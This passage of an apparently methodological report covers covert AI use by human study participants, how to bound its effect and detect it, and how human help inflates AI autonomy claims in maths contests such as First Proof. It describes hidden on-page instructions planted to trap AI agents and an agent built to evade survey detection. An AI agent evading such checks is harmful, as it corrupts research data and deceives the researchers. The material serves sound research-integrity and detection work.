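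At one extreme, the covert users would all have done just as well without AI, so the unaided success rate is the observed 45% and the uplift is 15 points. At the other extreme, they all succeeded only because of AI. Without it, 25 of the 45 successes per 100 people in the control arm would have been failures, so the unaided rate is 20% and the uplift is 40 points. Horowitz and Manski's formulas give the same lower limit of 20% for the unaided rate. They also give a tighter limit if covert use had nothing to do with ability. The 75 honest participants, 20 of whom succeeded, are then a fair sample, so the unaided rate is at least 26.7% and the uplift is at most 33.3 points.

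Better records also help. Suppose computer logs show that exactly a quarter of the control arm used AI covertly, and 60% of those users succeeded. At most 15 of the 45 successes can then be due to AI, so the uplift is between 15 and 30 points, even if covert use depended on ability. Narrowing this to a single figure of 20 points requires the further assumption that covert users gain as much from AI as everyone else.

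These ranges can settle a decision even though they are wide. If the danger level is 10 points, every value from 15 to 40 is above it, so the researchers don't need to investigate further, though they still have to allow for random error, which widens the range at each end. If the level is 25 points, they can't yet call the model safe. Bounds do need some assumptions to be useful. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* shows that for a yes-or-no outcome, bounds that assume nothing about how people came to use the treatment always include zero.

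### Dropping suspects and losing participants

In a randomised study, deleting the covert users and analysing everyone else undoes the randomisation, because the AI arm still contains the same kind of people. They can't be identified there, since everyone in that arm is allowed to use AI.

Suppose AI raises everyone's chance of success by 20 points, and the covert users are the strongest quarter of the control arm. They succeed 70% of the time unaided and 90% with AI, while everyone else succeeds 30% of the time unaided and 50% with AI. The control arm then averages 45% and the AI arm 60%. Dividing the 15-point difference by 0.75, the share of the control arm that worked without AI, gives the correct uplift of 20 points. If the researchers drop the covert users, the control arm's average falls to 30% and the uplift appears to be 30 points. If they count the covert users in the AI group instead,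 the uplift appears to be 36 points, because with 100 people in each arm, the 125 users average 66% and the 75 non-users average 30%.

If the covert users had been the weakest quarter, with an unaided success rate of 10% against 50% for the others, dropping them would have left an apparent uplift of only 10 points. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* does not recommend this kind of analysis. Dropping people can also distort a human baseline, even though it has no second arm to compare. If researchers treat very high scores as a sign of cheating, they will exclude some of the best honest participants and make the AI entry look better than it is. Some exclusions are unavoidable, and the *Principles and Guidelines* require researchers to register the criteria in advance and report the results with and without the excluded participants.

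Dropout can also bias the comparison. If people without AI get frustrated and leave, those who remain in the control arm will be unusually able or stubborn. Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, developed a way to bound the bias from a similar problem in a study of Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. He could observe wages only for people who had jobs, and the programme affected who had one.

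Lee's method trims the group that kept more of its people until both groups have kept the same share. Suppose an uplift study starts with 100 people in each arm, and 90 finish in the AI arm but only 72 in the control arm. The finishers average 60 points with AI and 50 without, an apparent uplift of 10. The surplus 18 people in the AI arm finished only because they had AI. Nobody knows which 18 they are, so the researcher tries both extremes. If removing the lowest 18 scores raises the AI arm's average to 66, and removing the highest 18 lowers it to 54, the uplift is between 4 and 16 points.

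The alternative is to fill in the missing scores with the worst and best possible values, an approach associated with Manski. On a scale of 0 to 100, this puts the AI arm's average between 54 and 64 and the control arm's between 36 and 64, so the uplift could be from −10 to 28 points. In Lee's data, where more than 40% of wages were missing four years after the programme began, the worst-case bounds on its effect ran from −75% to +80%. Trimming ruled out effects below −3.7% and above 11.2%.

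The narrower range applies only to people who would have finished in either arm, and it assumes that anyone who would finish without AI would also finish with it. Equal completion rates are reassuring only under the same assumption. If ten weak participants stayed in the study because they had AI and ten strong ones left because using it bored them, the rates would match but the two groups of finishers would still differ.

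## Preventing and detecting covert AI use by human participants

Every correction in the previous section needs an estimate of how many participants used AI covertly. Most of the evidence comes from *crowd work*, in which people do short paid tasks for researchers they never meet, through websites such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Crowd workers are an imperfect stand-in for the accountants or programmers in a human baseline, who earn more and may have a reputation to protect.

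### The first estimates

In June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Mechanical Turk $1 per summary to condense the abstracts of medical papers into about 100 words. They chose a task tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so the result was unlikely to be typical. Forty-four workers supplied 46 distinct summaries. To detect AI-written summaries, the researchers trained a classifier on human summaries from a study that predated ChatGPT and on 320 summaries they generated with ChatGPT. It correctly classified 99% of the summaries they had held back for testing.

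The classifier labelled 21 of the 46 new summaries as AI-written (46%, 95% interval 31% to 61%) at a probability threshold of 50%, and 15 (33%, 20% to 45%) at a threshold of 98%. The intervals are wide because there were so few summaries. Keystroke logs gave the estimate some support, because the classifier labelled as human all five summaries that workers had written without pasting. Workers had pasted text into the other 41, but pasting alone is weak evidence of AI use because they often pasted phrases from the abstract they were summarising.

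*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky et al., 2025) describes a follow-up run on Prolific a few weeks later. The researchers gave 161 workers the same kind of task without mentioning AI, and estimated that about a third of the summaries were AI-written. They then randomly assigned 720 workers to nine conditions, combining three kinds of request (none, indirect or direct) with three ways of presenting the text (as normal, as an image, or with copying and pasting disabled). Estimated use was 27.6% with no restrictions and 15.9% when workers received a direct request and saw the text as an image. This is a large reduction for two measures that take little effort, but about one participant in six would still be using AI.

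### Rates in 2025 and 2026

More recent studies mostly use surveys. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran one about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025 and logged what participants copied, pasted and typed. They suspected AI use if someone copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted into every open-ended question, or admitted using AI. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* draws on keystrokes from 928 Prolific participants in three studies that already discouraged cheating. The researchers checked by hand whether each flagged participant could have typed the answer they submitted.

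Participants can also have an AI agent operate the browser and complete the whole survey. Westwood built such an agent for *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), and it evaded detection 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys Scientists Rely On*. ResearchDMR objected in a letter that passing one survey is a much narrower feat than going undetected on a platform that tracks its members' identities, devices and behaviour for months. The objection is fair, and settling it requires looking for agents in real samples.

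Two studies have looked for AI agents among online survey respondents. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) put 12 detection tests into a survey, tried them on 211 people who took it in person, and used the best five on 893 respondents from seven online platforms. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covers 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and relies mainly on an automated check of each respondent's browser environment.

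| Study | What it counted | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Suspicious pasting or admitted AI use | 8% | 84% |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research* | Answers the participant could not have typed | About 9% | Not studied |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | Failing any of five AI tests | 6% | 41% |
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality* | AI agents and other bots | 1% or less | 11–16% |

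The rates differ partly because the studies counted different things. A person who asks a chatbot for one answer and pastes it in would count in the first two rows but probably not in the last. The samples were also small. The 8% is four people out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate from 2% to 19%. The 6% failure rate for a test on Prolific is not significantly higher than the 2.4% rate for one taken in person without AI.

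Mechanical Turk is the outlier in every study that included it, though AI may not fully explain why. The responses that *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality* flagged looked more like the work of scripted bots than of chatbots, and 41% of Xu and Malkin's Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which suggests coordination. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, so these rates now matter mainly to anyone still using a frozen baseline collected there.

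The reassuring figures for other platforms also call for caution. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that Prolific funded the ten-platform study, employs two of its authors, and supplied the detection tool. In a pilot, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood, who declined to collaborate, objected that outsiders can't verify this because Prolific hasn't given them the tool. A tool that flags 1% of respondents can't be wrongly flagging many people, so the remaining doubt is whether it misses AI agents.

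The fall from about 33% on Prolific in 2023 to 8 or 9% in 2025 is not good evidence that AI use declined, because the earlier workers were writing summaries and the later ones were mostly giving opinions. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review, still puts reported use at nearly a third for tasks that involve a lot of writing. A human baseline usually consists of hard questions with right answers, which may tempt participants to use AI more than an opinion survey would.

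The most worrying finding for human baselines, from *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research*, is that flagged participants outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. If 9% of a baseline group outperformed the rest by the full 1.5, the group's average would be about 0.135 standard deviations higher than its honest members' average, or about 2 points on a test with a standard deviation of 15.

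Researchers who collect human data know that participants may use AI, but often don't know what to do about it. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen AI-generated ones, and the proportion rose to 60% among those with more than five years' experience. Some of the other 56 may not have looked. Nearly all of the 44 had expected AI use. About a quarter of those who expected it took no precautions, and half of that quarter said they were unsure which to take. Nine of the 155 admitted to using generative AI to fill in the survey.

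### Prevention, from the cheapest measures to the strongest

Asking people not to use AI takes little effort, and without a clear request it is hard to say that a participant who used AI broke a rule. In the Prolific experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues, naming ChatGPT-style tools and directly asking workers not to use them significantly reduced use, but asking workers to summarise "in your own words" had no significant effect. Xu and Malkin asked participants to pledge to complete the survey without AI. Suspected use on Prolific fell from four people in 50 to none in 50, which could easily be chance.

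Requests not to use AI also deter some AI agents, because their developers have trained them to respect such rules. Xu and Malkin tested three commercial agents in February 2026. Anthropic's Claude completed the ordinary survey in 17 of 30 attempts, but refused every time when the survey asked for answers without AI. Perplexity's agent dropped from 21 completions to 7. Google's Gemini refused both versions. A participant determined to cheat could choose another agent. Requests can also have side effects. When Veselovsky and colleagues directly asked workers not to use AI, the workers' summaries contained less of the essential information, even among summaries that the classifier labeled as human-written.

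Payment schemes can also encourage covert AI use. Nature's *How to stop the survey-taking AI chatbots that threaten to upend social science* (2026) points out that platforms often pay a fixed amount based on a survey's estimated length, so participants who finish faster earn more per hour. Paying by the hour, up to a sensible limit, removes that motive. Generous pay isn't enough, since the Mechanical Turk workers of 2023 were earning about $15 an hour by the researchers' own estimate. In human baseline studies, researchers often offer bonuses for correct answers so that participants try hard, but this also rewards anyone who copies correct answers from a chatbot. It seems safer to pay for time and for following the protocol, and to keep accuracy bonuses for supervised sessions. This advice is inferred from the incentives, and the crowd-work studies have not tested it experimentally.

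Researchers can make AI less convenient to use by showing questions as images or disabling copying and pasting. Both measures reduced AI use in the Prolific experiment, but chatbots can now read images, and anyone can photograph a screen with a phone. When Xu and Malkin disabled pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still appeared to have used AI, and 29.4% gave worthless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question. Another 13.7% left no keystroke data, probably because they had tampered with the page's code. Blocking pasting also removes one of the best signals of AI use, so in an unsupervised online study, researchers will usually learn more by allowing people to paste and recording when they do it.

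A *locked browser*, like those universities use for online exams, prevents participants from opening other programs and websites during the session. Xu and Malkin suggest that crowd-work platforms should offer one. It suits a no-tools condition best. For a condition with internet access, researchers would have to list the permitted sites in advance, which would make the search less realistic. A locked browser also can't prevent participants from using AI on a second device, such as a phone.

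Screen recording leaves participants free to search and gives researchers evidence of what they did, including any AI summaries they saw by accident. It can't show a phone, although a camera placed behind the participant might. Someone also has to watch the recordings, and a hundred participants working for two hours each produce 200 hours of video. Reviewing a random fifth of the recordings takes 40 hours, and a participant who cheats still has an 80% chance of not being reviewed. Xu and Malkin describe recording as a last resort because it invades privacy. Cheating is harder in a live video call where participants answer aloud. In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) judge that supervised sessions of this kind offer the most verification of the measures they list but take considerable staff time.

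Researchers can also supply the computers and block AI services on the network, as Hong and colleagues did in their laboratory trial. A list of banned sites is easy to write but goes out of date within weeks, because new AI services appear and ordinary sites keep adding chatbots. A list of permitted sites is more secure but restricts what participants can look up. Neither list stops participants from using AI on a phone with mobile data. Participants who take the supplied computer home will probably also have another one there that they could use.

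The strongest measure is a supervised room in which staff collect phones, provide the computers and watch participants work. Contest organisers have long relied on this. Participants could still use AI during toilet breaks, or in the evenings if the study lasts several days. Supervision also limits the study to people who can travel to the room, which can seriously skew the sample when the researcher wants specialists. It would be far too expensive for a five-minute opinion survey, but it is probably worth the money for 30 accountants whose scores will serve as a frozen baseline for years, since any contamination will affect every comparison that uses them.

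When a study is too large to supervise everyone, researchers can recruit people willing to work either in a supervised room or at home, and randomly assign them to one or the other. Suppose the people in the room average 60%, those at home average 66%, and people who openly use AI average 90%. By the formula in the previous section, the covert share at home is about 6/30, or 20%. This estimate is rough. With 50 people in each setting and a standard deviation of 15 points, the 6-point gap has a margin of error of about 6 points, and being watched may itself change how well people work. But the comparison would reveal heavy contamination without relying on any detector.

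### What detection can and can't find

Keystroke and paste logs are the most useful records in an online study. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues flagged respondents whose typing was unusually fast or regular, who pressed too few keys for the length of their answer, or who pasted in ways that didn't fit human habits such as autocomplete. This test flagged every commercial agent that ran with simple instructions and none of the 211 people who took the survey in person, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 1.4%. Flagging every paste would work much less well, because a single paste is weak evidence of AI use. Xu and Malkin found at least one copy or paste in 31% of responses, and Rilla and colleagues recorded attempts to copy or paste by 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot.

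Logs have two weaknesses. First, new agents may enter text in new ways. Claude's agent, for example, filled in Xu and Malkin's survey without triggering any keyboard events, which is suspicious but would escape a rule that checks only for pasting. Second, and more serious for human baselines, participants can retype a chatbot's answers. Xu and Malkin doubt that many people do this, because it would save no time, which is reasonable when the answer is a paragraph of opinion. But if the answer to a tax question is "£4,310" or "C", it takes a second to type, and the log of a participant who got it from a phone will look the same as the log of one who worked it out.

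Text classifiers need longer answers, and off-the-shelf ones can be poor. When Veselovsky and colleagues generated ten summaries with ChatGPT in 2023, the commercial detector GPTZero recognised only six. Their own classifier was far more accurate because they had trained it on that exact task, using human answers from before ChatGPT, which a researcher with a new task doesn't have. Its high test score may also overstate its accuracy, since the AI summaries used to train and test it came from the same prompt, and a worker may well have used another.

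Researchers can also read the answers for signs of AI use. Xu and Malkin had two people rate every response, and the raters together suspected 18%. The raters did not suspect 11 participants who had been flagged by the logs or had admitted using AI, and they suspected six whom nothing else had flagged. Because Xu and Malkin had no independent record of who had used AI, nobody can tell whether the raters were right in those 17 cases or calculate true error rates for their paste rules.

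Researchers can add a sentence in transparent type telling the reader to choose an unlikely answer. People can't see it, but an agent that processes the whole page may follow it. When Zhang, Walatka and colleagues added such an instruction to two other tests, the share of Prolific respondents they flagged rose from 2.5% to 6%, while the share of verified humans flagged rose from 1.4% to 1.9%. A hidden instruction can also catch someone who copies the whole page into a chatbot, but not someone who photographs it. Newer agents increasingly recognise such traps. Researchers should also check how the page works with a screen reader, which may read the hidden sentence aloud to blind participants.

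Completion time is a popular but unreliable sign of AI use. Speed identifies people who aren't trying, whether or not they use AI. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 28 of the 44 researchers who had seen AI-generated answers took unusually fast completion as a sign. People who admitted to using AI in the Prolific experiment finished about 22% faster. But the suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's study had a median time of about ten minutes, compared with six for the rest. That difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that the suspected users were faster.

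Similar answers are evidence of AI use because chatbots tend to repeat themselves. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of Xu and Malkin's 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, most often Alan Turing, while only one of the other participants named a scientist. Similarity is weaker evidence in a test with right answers, because good participants will agree anyway. Shared wrong answers are stronger evidence, especially if the model under study makes the same mistakes, though people also share misconceptions.

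The general lesson from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues is to try every test on verified humans first. More than 16% of their in-person participants failed some of the 12 tests, and in an online sample those failures would have looked like many AI agents. They also commissioned an agent from an expert who knew all the tests, and after some refinement it was never caught. They find it reassuring that the agent cost $6.23 per survey when participants earned $1, but that reassurance doesn't apply to a human baseline that pays specialists hundreds of dollars for a day's work.

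### Peer prediction for multiple-choice answers

Most of the methods above don't work on multiple-choice answers, which have no writing style and take only one click. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, NeurIPS, 2025) offers a method that uses only the pattern of answers. It is a form of *peer prediction*, which scores people by how well their answers predict those of others and needs no answer key. Ordinary peer prediction fails when participants copy from the same chatbot, because their answers then agree closely. The new method checks whether participants still agree after the researcher accounts for the chatbot's answer.

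Suppose workers are labelling online comments as toxic or harmless. The researcher also has a model label the comments, and selects those it called toxic. Two honest workers, Anna and Ben, each label 40% of these comments harmless, and they agree on 80% of them. Anna's label for one comment matches Ben's label for a different comment 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Anna's score is the difference between the two rates, 0.28. Carl copies the model, so he labels all of these comments toxic. His labels match Ben's 60% of the time, whether they are for the same comment or different ones, so he scores zero. The full method repeats this for the comments the model called harmless, and averages over many pairs of workers.

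The researchers tested the method on four sets of real human labels, replacing some workers with simulated cheaters. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen honest worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater, which would be 50% by guessing. When the AI cheaters used GPT-4, the averages ranged from 85% to 94%. The method's performance also varied less than that of its rivals when the mix of cheaters changed. But at 85%, a cheater outranks an honest worker about one time in seven, and some real workers scored below the average cheater. Some of these workers may have already been cheating or been given hard questions.

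The method works best when the researcher uses the same model as the cheaters, since answers from a different model leave some of the copying unexplained. The theory also covers people who copy on some questions and work honestly on the rest, but not people who think about every question and then blend their answer with the model's. A bigger obstacle for capability tests is that Zhang, Pang and colleagues designed the method for tasks on which human judgement is the standard, such as rating preferences or offensiveness, while researchers often want a human baseline because the model may be better than people. They could still use low scores to choose which sessions to examine, but low scores are not proof of copying.

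### Confidential self-reports

Asking participants afterwards whether they used AI is easy, and some users admit it if the researcher promises that it won't affect their pay. Many don't, so an admission rate is best read as a minimum. In the Prolific experiment, only 11 of the 31 workers whom strict behavioural rules had identified as AI users admitted it. None of Xu and Malkin's 150 Prolific participants did, although the paste rules had flagged five.

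Self-reports are still worth collecting because they identify people whom other methods miss. In the Prolific experiment, another 31 workers admitted using AI although neither the rules nor the classifier had flagged them. AI agents disclosed AI use more readily than people did. In Xu and Malkin's survey, Perplexity's agent reported it in 27 of 28 cases and Claude's in 34 of 35. A good question covers what the participant used and for which part of the task, since using AI to translate the instructions is very different from pasting in its answers.

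### Correcting the flagged share

The share of participants whom a detector flags is not the share who used AI. The *sensitivity* of a detector is the proportion of AI users it flags, and its *specificity* is the proportion of non-users it leaves alone. If *c* is the true share of covert users:

share flagged = *c* × sensitivity + (1 − *c*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *c* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening:

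*c* = (share flagged + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a detector with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 30% of participants, the estimated share who covertly used AI is (0.30 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.25/0.75, or 33%. Among 1,000 participants, there would be about 333 covert users, of whom the detector would flag about 267 and miss about 67. It would also flag about 33 of the 667 honest participants. Veselovsky and colleagues made a similar adjustment for participants on Prolific, which raised their estimate from 33.3% to 35.4%.

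The correction depends on accurate error rates. If the sensitivity were 60%, the same 30% flagged would imply that 45% of participants used AI. If the specificity were 90% and the sensitivity 80%, it would imply 29%. The correction also increases sampling error. With 200 participants, the interval around the flagged 30% is about 6 points either way, and dividing by 0.75 widens it to more than 8. When the detector flags fewer people than its false-positive rate would predict, the formula gives a negative number, which is best read as a sign that covert use is too rare for this detector to measure.

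Zhang, Walatka and colleagues flagged 41% of participants on Mechanical Turk, using tests with a 2.4% false-positive rate. If the tests catch every agent, the formula puts the true share of AI users at about 40%. The tests caught nearly every agent, but when a person helped OpenAI's Atlas browser agent through the survey, they flagged only two-thirds of the attempts. If all the AI users on Mechanical Turk had worked like that, the true share would be 60%. For Prolific, the corresponding figures are about 4% and 6%.

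When few participants use AI, even a detector with a 5% false-positive rate can flag more honest people than cheaters. In a study of 1,000 people of whom 2% use AI, the detector in the example would flag 16 of the 20 users and 49 honest participants, so three-quarters of its flags would be false. If nobody cheated, it would flag 50 honest participants. Adding detectors raises the overall false-positive rate if one flag is enough to accuse someone. Five independent tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, would together flag about 23% of honest people.

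### Deciding whom to exclude

Researchers can use a loose rule to estimate the overall rate of AI use, because the correction accounts for the rule's errors, but they should require more evidence to exclude an individual. Requiring flags from two independent detectors like the one above lowers the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.25%, but it also lowers the sensitivity from 80% to 64%. In practice, two signals are rarely independent. For example, a person who drafts answers in a word processor will produce both a large paste and polished text.

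Researchers should write the exclusion rule before collecting data, and apply it before looking at anyone's score. The rule should specify which signals count, how many a participant must trigger, and who decides unclear cases. It should not use high scores as a signal, and in an uplift study the main analysis should keep everyone, for the reasons given in the previous section. Current practice is looser. Of the 44 researchers in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues who had found AI-generated answers, 57% excluded them and 14% kept them without special treatment. Like the *Principles and Guidelines*, Velutharambath and colleagues recommend reporting results before and after filtering. If the accountants average 67% with everyone included and 61% without the flagged participants, readers need both figures to judge whether a model that scored 64% outperformed the accountants.

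Participants suspected of using AI can lose pay and future work as well as their place in the data. In the same survey, 39% of the researchers who had found AI-generated answers rejected the submissions, 39% blocked the workers and 16% withheld payment. Those penalties are hard to justify on the evidence of a detector that may be wrong about many of the people it flags. Xu and Malkin paid everyone regardless of suspicion, which is fairer and makes it easier for participants to be honest afterwards. Before penalising someone, researchers should show them the evidence and ask for an explanation.

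People writing in a second language are at particular risk of being wrongly flagged for AI use. They have more reason to draft elsewhere, check their grammar and paste in the result, which is the behavior paste rules are designed to flag, and a rater may find their corrected prose suspiciously smooth. Researchers can reduce the problem by providing translations and accepting answers in the participant's own language. They should also measure the false-positive rate separately for second-language writers working under supervision. If one participant in five is writing in a second language, an average rate of 2% could mean 1% for native speakers and 6% for second-language writers.

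Getting better evidence of covert AI use usually requires more surveillance of participants. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* advises that keystroke logs should record only how people entered text, such as by typing or pasting, and never sensitive content. It also warns that checking internet addresses may conflict with European data-protection law. Xu and Malkin also recorded the pasted text, with participants' consent, and caught one person who had pasted the words "Ask ChatGPT" from the chatbot's menu and deleted them before submitting. A reasonable compromise is to store the length of each paste and how much of it matches the question, and discard the rest. Screen recordings are harder to limit because private messages can appear at any time, so supplying a computer with nothing personal on it protects participants better than promises about how researchers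 will handle the video.

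## Keeping human help out of AI entries

Researchers can put human participants in a supervised room, but most AI entries run on their developers' own computers, and the developers decide which records to publish. Evaluators therefore need to know at what points people can intervene in a run, and which kinds of intervention make it wrong to call the result the machine's own work.

### Where people can enter a run

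Once people know the task, the main test of anything they do is whether it required them to understand the task or judge an answer to it. Suggesting a proof by induction requires this, while converting a file to another format does not.

| What a person does | Ordinary engineering if | Undermines a claim of autonomy if |
|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | They only change the file format | They settle an ambiguity or point to the main difficulty |
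| Writes a scaffold | They finish it before seeing the task | They design it around this task |
| Changes a prompt | They are practising on other tasks | They have seen this task or the system's attempts at it |
| Gives a hint | Never | Always, even if it is only "try your second idea again" |
| Restarts a run | It crashed, and a rule written beforehand allows a restart | They think the answer is wrong |
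| Chooses which output to submit | They follow a fixed rule, such as taking the first | They compare the answers |
| Repairs the answer | They fix the typesetting so that the file opens | They fill a gap or correct a step |
| Publishes the results | They report every attempt | They report only the successes |

Publishing only successes doesn't make any single success less autonomous, but it leads readers to overestimate how often the system can manage alone.

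Restating a problem before an AI attempts it can decide the result. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Aletheia, Google DeepMind's agent for research mathematics, attempted open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Of its 63 technically correct answers, 50 relied on a reading that Erdős hadn't intended, often one that made the problem trivial. A person who reworded those problems beforehand would have ruled out the unintended readings.

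Repairs can also be hard to classify. Suppose an expert reads a proof and asks about a doubtful step, and the system then fills the gap. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this might still count as autonomous if the full transcript is public and observers agree that the question contained no mathematical ideas. But the paper also concedes that knowing which step to ask about takes expertise. That seems the stronger point, because the question shows the system where its proof is weak.

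### How much selection adds

A person can raise an AI system's score a great deal without contributing any ideas, by choosing among its outputs. Suppose a system solves a task in 20% of runs. The chance that five independent runs all fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If a person who can recognise success picks from the five, the system appears to solve the task 67% of the time. With two runs the figure is 36%, and with ten it is 89%. Picking at random would leave the success rate at 20%, so the gain depends entirely on the person's judgement.

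If the scaffold did the picking, 67% would be a fair score for the entry, though it would take five times the computation. A scaffold can do this for proofs written in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. For proofs in ordinary prose, picking the right one may take a specialist, and the claim is supposed to be that the system doesn't need one.

The calculation also assumes that success varies from run to run on the same task. If a system scores 20% because it always solves one task in five and never solves the others, extra runs will not solve any more tasks. Real systems fall between these two cases. When Google DeepMind ran two versions of Aletheia on ten research problems in February 2026, one version solved four and the other five. The headline result was six, the "best of 2", and Feng and colleagues acknowledge using their own expertise to choose the preferred solutions.

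Selective publication has a similar effect across teams and tasks. If 100 teams independently try a system with a 1% chance of solving an open problem, there is a 63% chance that at least one will have a success to announce. The Erdős study is unusual in reporting the full count. Aletheia attempted 700 problems and returned 212 candidate solutions, of which mathematicians could grade 200. They found 137 fundamentally flawed. Only 13 of the rest answered the question Erdős meant. Four of those were new, and two of the four solved only part of a problem. Announcing just the four new results would have been accurate, but it would have left out the success rate, which was below 1%. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests models on randomly sampled conjectures, so nobody can choose the ones that make a model look good.

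### Autonomy scales and interaction records

Several groups have proposed scales for how much of a result is the AI's own work. Feng and colleagues rate who supplied the mathematics as primarily human (H), collaborative (C) or essentially autonomous (A), and separately rate the result's significance from 0 (negligible novelty) to 4 (a landmark). The separate ratings are useful because "AI solves decades-old problem without help" could describe an A0 result, which is essentially autonomous but has negligible novelty. It does describe three of the four new Erdős solutions, which are rated A0, while the fourth is rated A1.

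Level A is looser than it sounds because it rules out only "essential" human intervention. The Erdős solutions qualified even though people had corrected minor inaccuracies in some of them. Under a strict no-help rule, those corrections would have to be reported.

Scales for scientific research generally use a single number, but the same number can mean different things on different scales. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), Level 4 is the top of the scale, but a person still inspects the work periodically and adjusts the plan. In *AutoResearch AI* (2026), Level 4 is also the top, and the AI controls the workflow, carries it out and validates the results. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reserves Level 4 for systems that run a research programme within a domain set by people, and Level 5 for systems that choose their own problems. A developer who advertises a "Level 4" system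 has therefore said little about who was steering it.

A single level for a whole project can also hide large differences between its parts. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, has a separate set of levels for running and monitoring experiments. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) recommends that AI companies report automation levels for each category of research task, because aggregate shares can hide lines of work in which AI leads every step. In a contest, an aggregate can instead overstate the AI's contribution. An entry could be "95% autonomous" by working time even if a human supplied the deciding idea in the other 5%.

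A plain description of what people did is usually more informative than a level. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that a system called Aria proved 4,257 lemmas over about 16 days. The only human action was starting the run, and nobody looked at a goal, wrote a proof step or restarted it. This description is specific enough that a sceptic would know what would disprove it.

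For collaborations, Feng and colleagues propose a *human–AI interaction card*, a short table of who did what in order, with a link to the raw prompts and outputs. The card for one paper lists three human requests to calculate certain constants in geometry, each followed by a correct solution from Aletheia. Another card ends with the human authors turning Aletheia's outline into a full proof. The cards make it easy to see who supplied what, but they cover only the work done after someone has chosen the problem. The first paper grew out of a wider set of tests in which Aletheia made no progress on most problems, and its card doesn't mention those tests.

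### First Proof

The best-documented attempt to enforce autonomy is First Proof, which eleven mathematicians started in February 2026. They chose ten questions from their own research that they had solved but never posted online (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, *First Proof*, 2026). They published the questions on 5 February, invited anyone to try them, and kept the answers encrypted until 13 February.

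On their website, the organisers asked for proofs produced "in an autonomous way", with no human input for "any mathematical idea or content" and no help in isolating the core of the problem. Ideally, they also wanted complete transcripts, but they enforced no rules and graded nothing. In their own tests, they gave each system one attempt, though they expected a dialogue would have produced better answers.

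Google DeepMind's team pasted the problems into Aletheia word for word and passed its outputs through a verification prompt written beforehand. They say nobody intervened while it generated solutions. They did choose between the two versions' answers. They thought the rules allowed this, but called such selection "a potentially huge performance advantage".

OpenAI's staff were more involved. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), they sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful, and asked it to expand or clarify proofs after experts had commented. They also passed material back and forth between the model and ChatGPT, and for some problems chose the best of a few attempts. OpenAI considered five solutions likely to be correct and withdrew its initial confidence in a sixth. It described the process as "not as clean as we would like", and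 later added an appendix of prompts meant to simulate the staff's interactions with the model. A simulation is less useful than the transcript the organisers had asked for, because readers can't check what the staff wrote.

Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* called the human involvement "strictly against the rules". That is a little strong, since nobody enforced the experiment's rules, and it is debatable whether a strategy the model had already tried counts as a human idea. But a person had to judge which strategies were promising, so the solutions are poor evidence of what the model could do alone. OpenAI itself said there was "limited human supervision".

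Google and OpenAI solved eight problems between them, at least in part, compared with three for the public. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* lists better unreleased models, better scaffolds and undisclosed human input as possible explanations. The February results are not enough to tell which of these caused the gap.

For the second batch, the organisers ran every system themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) accepted only code that called publicly available models, and required it to attempt all ten problems in one shot within 24 hours. They started each system on a fresh rented computer, collected the answers and published the code and logs. Two or three referees graded each solution without knowing which system had written it. The organisers rate autonomy as "Not verified"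 for the first batch and "Near-guaranteed" for the second.

"Near" seems the right word because the programs had internet access, so one could in principle have sent a problem to a waiting person, and the models ran on their developers' servers, where the organisers couldn't check for human help. Getting help either way would have been risky because the code and logs were due to be published. The organisers also fixed minor typesetting errors in the submissions, which is harmless by the test above.

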